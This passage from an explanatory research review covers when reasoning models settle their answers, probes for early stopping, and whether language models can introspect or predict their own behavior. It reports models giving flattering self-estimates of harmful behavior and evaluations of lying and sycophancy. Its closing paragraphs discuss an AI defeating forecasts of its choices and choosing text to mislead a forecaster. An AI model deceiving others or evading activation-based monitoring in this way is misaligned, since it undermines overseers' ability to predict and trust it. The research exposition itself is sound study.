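Two other studies made a model answer after every sentence of its reasoning to find the point at which its answer settles. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for the last change in the forced answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) looked for the sentence that most increased the model's confidence.

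| | Datta and colleagues | Scalena and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3 (four sizes), GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 26B |
| Main tasks | Multiple choice, numeric answers, search queries, choosing a software tool | Competition math, logic puzzles, graduate-level science |
| Chains of thought included | Also those where the answer never changed | Only those where reasoning clearly helped |
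| When the answer settled | In Qwen3-4B it changed in only 32% of cases, and 760 tokens on average followed the last change | After 13–23% of the tokens in Gemma and 43–68% in GPT-OSS |
| Stopping with a probe | Qwen3-4B saved about 500 tokens and lost under 2 points of accuracy | On one math test, GPT-OSS saved 39% of its tokens and kept 89% of its accuracy, or saved 26% and kept 98% |

The 32% figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Not counting brief flips, Qwen3-4B changed its choice of tool about 1% of the time and its numeric answers about three quarters of the time. Scalena and colleagues left out questions a model could answer correctly without reasoning, so their results show how early an answer settles when the reasoning matters. Even on the remaining questions, much of the text came after the answer settled. Confidence also rose abruptly. In GPT-OSS, the largest rise was typically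 4.6 times the second largest.

Scalena and colleagues tested whether the later sentences mattered by changing some of the numbers in GPT-OSS's reasoning on competition problems. The model still gave its original answer 61% of the time when they kept only the text up to the settling point and altered 20% of its numbers, and 95% of the time when they kept the whole text and altered 20% of the numbers after that point. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because in the second case the model could still read the intact reasoning before that point, which had been enough to produce the answer.

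A model may well settle on a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Datta and colleagues' model was right only 5% of the time, yet half of its reasoning came after its answer last changed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, found the same in simple arithmetic tasks, where they calculated Qwen3-4B's preference between two answers directly from the probabilities it gave each. The preference settled 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared and always matched the answer the model gave, including on a task where 16% of the answers were wrong.

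How early a model's answer can be read depends on the definition used. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) counts from the first time a trial answer matches the final one, and finds that 41–52% of the tokens come later. But the answer may change again after that first match. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) requires the answer to be right and to stay right from then on. In its arithmetic tasks, models could often give the right answer before reasoning but stopped giving it partway through, and most answers became stable only near the end.

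### A readable answer may only be the next word

A model often mentions several options in its chain of thought before choosing one. Just before it writes an option's name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it, so a probe that detects this information might appear to have found the final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this by training two probes on the same activations, taken just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong option in an artificial reasoning task. One probe identified the option the model was about to mention 97% of the time. The other identified the final answer 22% of the time, when chance was 19%. The final answer became readable just before the model wrote it, with accuracy rising from 18% sixteen tokens before to 86% one token before.

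Han and colleagues found the opposite in another experiment, where Qwen3-8B reasoned about general-knowledge questions from MMLU. There, the final answer was much easier to read than the next option. It is unclear why the results differ, because the two experiments used different models, tasks and probes. The second is closer to Boppana and colleagues' study, which also used forced answering as a check. Ashok and May's probes read only the question, when the model is usually about to begin an explanation, so confusion between the next option and the final answer is less likely to affect them.

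### Is the forecast worth following?

We can apply the rule from the first section to OpenBookQA, a dataset of elementary science questions. Ashok and May trained probes on other multiple-choice datasets and then used them on this one, where they saved 68% of the cost and lost 0.4 points of accuracy. Let *C* be the price of a full chain of thought and *V* the value of getting a right answer instead of a wrong one. Running the probe costs almost nothing, so following it when it is confident is worthwhile if

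0.004*V* < 0.68*C*, or *V* < 170*C*.

If a chain of thought costs a tenth of a cent, the operator should use the probe as long as a right answer is worth less than 17 cents. The loss in accuracy is small and therefore hard to measure precisely. If the true loss were 1.34 points, the largest among the 27 datasets, the limit would fall to about 5 cents.

The operator also has to pay to train the probe, because each training example requires the model to reason through a question to the end. Ashok and May found that fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough. If training and calibration together take 1,000 full chains of thought and a right answer is worth 8.5 cents, the probe saves a net 0.034 cents per question and pays for itself after about 2,900 questions.

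Once the probe is in use, the system gives the probe's confident forecasts as its answers, so the operator has to check them by letting the model finish reasoning on a random sample of questions. This check would also show whether users have begun to ask questions unlike those in the calibration set.

### Is the rest of the reasoning wasted?

If the answer really has settled, more reasoning can't improve it. But Scalena and colleagues warn that the later text may still be useful, because it might help the model judge its confidence or handle follow-up questions. Forced answering also shows only what the model would answer if stopped at that point, so the operator can't yet know whether the answer would have changed later.

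Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, set out what the operator needs to compare. Let *π* be the probability that the model's answer would be right if it stopped now, Φ the probability that its answer will be right if it continues, *K* the expected number of further tokens and *λ* the price of a token, measured in right answers. The value of continuing is

Φ − *π* − *λK*.

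A probe that forecasts only whether the model will end up right estimates Φ, which isn't enough to decide whether to stop the model early. Suppose two chains of thought each have a 50% chance of ending in a right answer, but if stopped now, the first would be right 75% of the time and the second 25%. The operator should stop the first and, unless tokens are very expensive, let the second continue.

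Zhou and colleagues measured these quantities with small versions of DeepSeek-R1 on math problems. They took 379 places in the reasoning where the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, already had the right answer, and let it continue four times from each. In 348 cases, all four continuations kept the right answer, and accuracy fell by 3.6 points on average across all the cases. Even a perfect stopping rule that knew the right answers would have raised accuracy by only about two points, so stopping early mainly saves tokens.

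Long chains of thought can also look harmful because easy problems finish early, usually with correct answers. Accuracy among the chains still running then falls even if no answer gets worse. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, this accuracy fell by 8.3 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4.4 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. But when Zhou and colleagues compared the same chains before and after further reasoning, accuracy rose by 8.5 and 20 points, respectively.

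More reasoning can also correct a mistake that a model would make if forced to answer immediately. At 90 of the points where the smallest model had the right answer, Zhou and colleagues inserted a one-sentence false correction that gave a wrong answer. The model was then right only 32% of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 94% of the time when allowed to continue, which is about as often as without the false correction.

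Models don't always recover from their own mistakes this way. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text. In about a third of them, the model had settled on the wrong option by the middle of its reasoning and kept it to the end. Stopping at the midpoint in those cases would have saved computation but produced the same wrong answer.

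Where reasoning does help, each additional right answer can cost little. If the 7-billion-parameter model gains 20 percentage points by reasoning for another 2,048 tokens on each question, it uses about 10,000 tokens per additional right answer, which cost about one cent at $1 per million tokens.

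## Whether a language model predicts itself better than an outsider can

An operator needs access to a model's activations to predict its answer with a probe. Asking the model would be simpler, if it could predict its own answer accurately. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether language models can predict their own behavior better than an equally well-informed outsider can.

Researchers asked a model ordinary questions, such as whether a company should charge its customers for software updates. Then, without showing the model its answers, they asked it about them, for example whether it would have chosen the more wealth-seeking option. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the correct replies, and fine-tuned a second model on the same data about the first. Both then predicted the first model's behavior on new sets of questions. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behavior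 correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on Llama's records, did so 31.8% of the time.

This advantage appeared only in simple tasks. The models couldn't predict properties of longer texts they would write, and their skill didn't carry over to tasks unlike those they were trained on. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that the model may be simulating itself, by processing the quoted question as it normally would and reading off the answer. That would explain the failure on longer texts, because a model that replies immediately can't simulate a whole page first.

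### Why the definition of introspection includes cost

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) defines introspection as a process that gives information about an AI's internal states. The process must be more reliable than any that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less.

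Song and colleagues were responding to a looser definition, under which a model introspects if it correctly describes an internal state and that state caused the description. Their counterexample is an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer just as well.

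Without the condition about computation, hardly anything would count as introspection, because an outsider with a copy of the model and unlimited computing power could run it as often as necessary and match almost any self-report. A self-report is useful when it saves that work. It can be imperfect as long as it is better than what an outsider could learn with the same amount of computation. Song and colleagues count computation rather than money, so running the model on less efficient hardware doesn't change whether it introspects.

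The researchers tested the definition on *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) wrote a sentence and then classified their temperature as high or low. The researchers varied the temperature from 0 to 2 and asked for factual, neutral or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models' answer was nearly always "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting.

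In the second study, the models judged whether sentences, including some by other models, were written at a clearly low or high temperature. They did no better than chance, and no better at judging their own temperature than another model's. This is good evidence about whether models can judge temperature, but a model may not need information about its temperature to answer a question, so the result is weak evidence about whether it can predict its answers.

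### One answer or a general tendency

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests self-prediction without fine-tuning. In one task, a model predicts, without reasoning first, which word it will write at a given position, up to the tenth. In another, it predicts what it will conclude after reasoning about a moral dilemma with two options. Across all tasks combined, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021).

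In the dilemma task, the researchers let a model reason through each dilemma ten times and recorded how often it chose each option. They then asked it to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning, and separately to answer immediately. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were, so it could partly foresee how reasoning would change its answer. That comparison alone doesn't show that the model has inside knowledge of itself, since it might know in general how people or AI systems change their minds after thinking.

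In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found almost no advantage when models predicted their own broader tendencies. They tested twelve models on nine evaluations of behavior, including bias, lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. Each model predicted how often it would behave a certain way in each of many conditions. The table shows how well different forecasts tracked the differences between conditions, measured as a correlation (1 is perfect, 0 is none).

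| Source of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| An outside model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given those questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
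| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | 0.53 |

A model's predictions from the test questions fit its own behavior only slightly better than other models' behavior (0.27 against 0.25). Larger models did no better at this. In some evaluations all the models behaved alike, so each had little distinctive behavior to predict. But in others most of the measurable variation was specific to each model, and the models still didn't predict it well.

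The one clear effect of asking models about "you" instead of AI agents in general was a more flattering answer. Given only a description, models estimated their own rate of harmful behavior to be about 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general.

A difference in tasks may explain why these results seem to contradict those of Binder and of Naphade and colleagues. When a model predicts its answer to a single question, it can carry out the processing that the answer depends on, but when it predicts how often it will behave a certain way across hundreds of situations, it has no stored rate to look up. Blandfort and Pawar suggest this explanation, which also fits the earlier failure on longer texts. It remains a conjecture because nobody has compared the two kinds of prediction using the same models and controls.

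When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behavior, the models got better at predicting the kind of behavior in the training data, but the training also changed that behavior. Their predictions therefore partly described the models as they were before training. Pollsters face the same problem when publishing a forecast changes the vote. Repeating the measurement and training might eventually produce a model that describes itself correctly, but a single round can't show whether it would.

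*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations of its answers helped someone else predict the model more than explanations of the same answers by models from other families did. This held for every family tested. So a model's account of an answer it has given can contain useful information about the model, even if its unaided forecasts of its general behavior don't.

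### Inside knowledge that isn't self-prediction

Other studies from 2026 test for inside knowledge without asking a model to predict its own behavior. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes used that model's activations, and others used a different model's activations on the same question. On ordinary test sets, the model's own activations gave no reliable advantage. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math problems, so one model's activations predicted another's success well.

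On questions where the models differed, probes on the model's own activations did about 5% better for factual questions and no better for math. The researchers suggest that models differ in which facts they can retrieve from memory. Because the probes made these predictions, the study shows that some private information exists but not that a model can report it.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can detect changes to their internal states. He recorded the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He told the model that this might happen and asked whether it detected anything. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, before writing anything from which they could have inferred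 it.

Singh and colleagues doubt that this shows awareness specifically of an internal change. They repeated the test on open models and added a condition in which they left the model's activations alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported this as an injected thought too. Even when "the text manipulated me" was one of the possible answers, the models couldn't reliably distinguish the prompt from an injection, so they may have detected only that something was odd.

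This weakens Lindsey's interpretation but does not refute his result, because Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude models he used. In another of Lindsey's experiments, models could copy a sentence correctly while naming a concept injected at the same time, which suggests some ability to distinguish text from internal changes.

Singh and colleagues also reexamined studies in which models predict labels computed from their own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input matched or beat the models. When the researchers made the labels independent of the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label. Studies of whether models can predict their own behavior need the same check, because a model that predicts its answer from the wording of the question uses only information that an outsider also has.

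### Training a forecaster once

An outsider can also learn about a model by running it many times, but this takes a lot of computation if the model reasons at length. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, pay for the repeated runs once and train a forecaster on the results. The forecaster reads a single finished chain of thought and its answer, and predicts one of two things:

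- how likely the model is to give the same answer if it runs again;
- how much removing each part of the question would change the answer.

To get training data, the researchers ran the model ten times on each question and, for the second task, ten more times on each shortened version. The forecaster started as a copy of the model, with an added component that outputs a number. Training took less than a day on four graphics processors.

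The researchers compared it with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same chains of thought and used more than 10,000 times as much computation. For the small model Qwen3.5-2B, the rank correlations between forecasts and actual behavior were:

| Forecaster | Repeating the answer | Effect of removing part of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
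| GPT-5.4 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The researchers also had OLMo-3-7B-Think, the main model in the study, read its own chain of thought and make the forecasts. It did much worse than the trained forecaster and worse than the two large models. Only the forecaster had been trained for the task, so this comparison differs somewhat from the one Binder set up.

The forecaster isn't entirely an outsider either, because it starts from OLMo's weights. When the researchers started from random weights instead, its correlation on the second task fell from 0.72 to 0.53. When they kept OLMo's weights fixed and trained only the added component, it fell to 0.25. Starting from OLMo's weights helped, but the researchers had to train those weights further for the forecaster to predict well. It is also unclear whether the forecaster would be an outsider under Song and colleagues' definition, since thousands of recorded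 runs could count as special knowledge.

An operator has to count the runs used to produce the forecaster's training data. Suppose the data consists of 10,000 questions with ten runs each, or 100,000 runs. Without the forecaster, the operator would run the model once on every new question, then nine more times to see whether it repeats its answer. The forecaster needs the first run as input but replaces the other nine, so it would save 100,000 runs after about 11,000 new questions. This leaves out the computation used for the training itself.

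The forecaster may also need new training when the questions change. One trained on two other datasets had a correlation of only 0.005 when predicting repeated answers to logic puzzles. This rose to 0.44 after brief training on the puzzles. Levy and colleagues haven't shown that it would work on very different tasks.

### Showing a model its own forecast

The model sees none of these forecasts. No published experiment appears to have shown a language model a forecast of its next answer and checked whether it then gives that answer or a different one. The closest experiments show a model an answer that it gave earlier, or seems to have given.

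In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then asked again. The second time, the model saw either its first answer or "xx" in its place, along with advice that supposedly came from another model. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, the model never changed its answer.

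We can treat the first answer as a forecast of the second. It was right 67.5% of the time when hidden from the model and 86.9% when shown to it. The forecast was the same in both cases, so the extra 19 points came from the model's response to seeing it. For the same reason, an operator who showed a model a probe's forecasts and then measured their accuracy would overrate the probe.

An earlier answer can also affect the answer to a different question. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) placed a "yes" or "no" in the model's own earlier turn, which shifted its answer to a second question. Removing a single direction from the activations eliminated at least 83% of this effect. But Gemma gave too much weight to advice that contradicted its first answer, so a forecast from another model that named the wrong option might change Gemma's answer.

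Some models can also deliberately avoid the answer they would probably have given, at least when asked to. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) told models that their earlier answer to a question was wrong and asked for a different one, without showing them the original. To succeed, a model had to work out what it would have said and choose something else. To allow for random changes, he compared this with a version that described the earlier answer as "lost in transmission". Some recent models did modestly better than in that version, and none of the simpler explanations he tested accounted for the success of the GPT models.

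None of this shows how a model would respond to a real forecast. A model told "you answered B" has a past answer to be consistent with, but if it is told "you will answer B", it can still make the forecast false by answering differently.

### What a cheap outside forecast changes between models

In the trust game, Alice paid $7,000 for an exact simulation of Bobble's AI. A trained forecaster would be cheaper to use but would make mistakes. The following calculation, which isn't from any of these papers, shows how that changes the game. Suppose a forecast costs $100 and is right 95% of the time, whether the AI is going to cooperate or defect. Alice hands over her money only after a forecast of cooperation. With *d* as the probability that the AI defects, and payoffs in thousands of dollars, trusting blindly and buying the forecast are equally good for her when

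25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* = 0.95 × 25(1 − *d*) − 0.05 × 100*d* − 0.1.

This gives *d* ≈ 1.4%, compared with 7% for the exact simulation. Alice's average gain rises from $16,250 to about $23,250, even though the forecast is sometimes wrong.

But accuracy can't fall too far. If Alice checks every time and the forecast is right with probability *a*, cooperating earns Bobble 25*a* and defecting earns it 150(1 − *a*). Cooperating is better only if

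*a* > 6/7 ≈ 85.7%.

Below that, Bobble does better with an AI that always defects and that the forecaster sometimes wrongly expects to cooperate, so Alice walks out no matter how little the forecast costs.

Asking the AI what it will do takes even less effort, but Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that its answer would be flattering and nearly useless. Alice may predict better by looking at the situation. *Framing the Game* (2025) used a simple classifier to predict whether language models would cooperate or defect in a game. The classifier used four features of the scenario, including its topic and who the players were, and did clearly better than guessing without access to the models' code or activations.

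A model that deals with other models can use such forecasts too. It seems to know about as much about a typical AI system as about itself, so it can start with what AI agents generally do in this situation. It should be careful with evidence that its partner is similar, because models can agree by chance. Kundu and colleagues measured similarity in one test with multiple-choice questions about decision theory, on which two models answering at random would agree about 34% of the time. So 34% agreement on that test is no evidence that the other model will make the same choice.

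The model on the other side can't count on predicting its own choice before its partner does. It could still make a forecast false by reading it and doing the opposite, as in the diagonal argument, so the partner should keep the forecast secret. Hiding its choice from a forecaster that reads its activations looks harder. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) reports small and inconsistent effects when four open models repeated a fixed sentence for 50 turns and tried to raise a score computed from their activations. But a trading partner usually sees only the text a model writes, and the model can choose that text to mislead.
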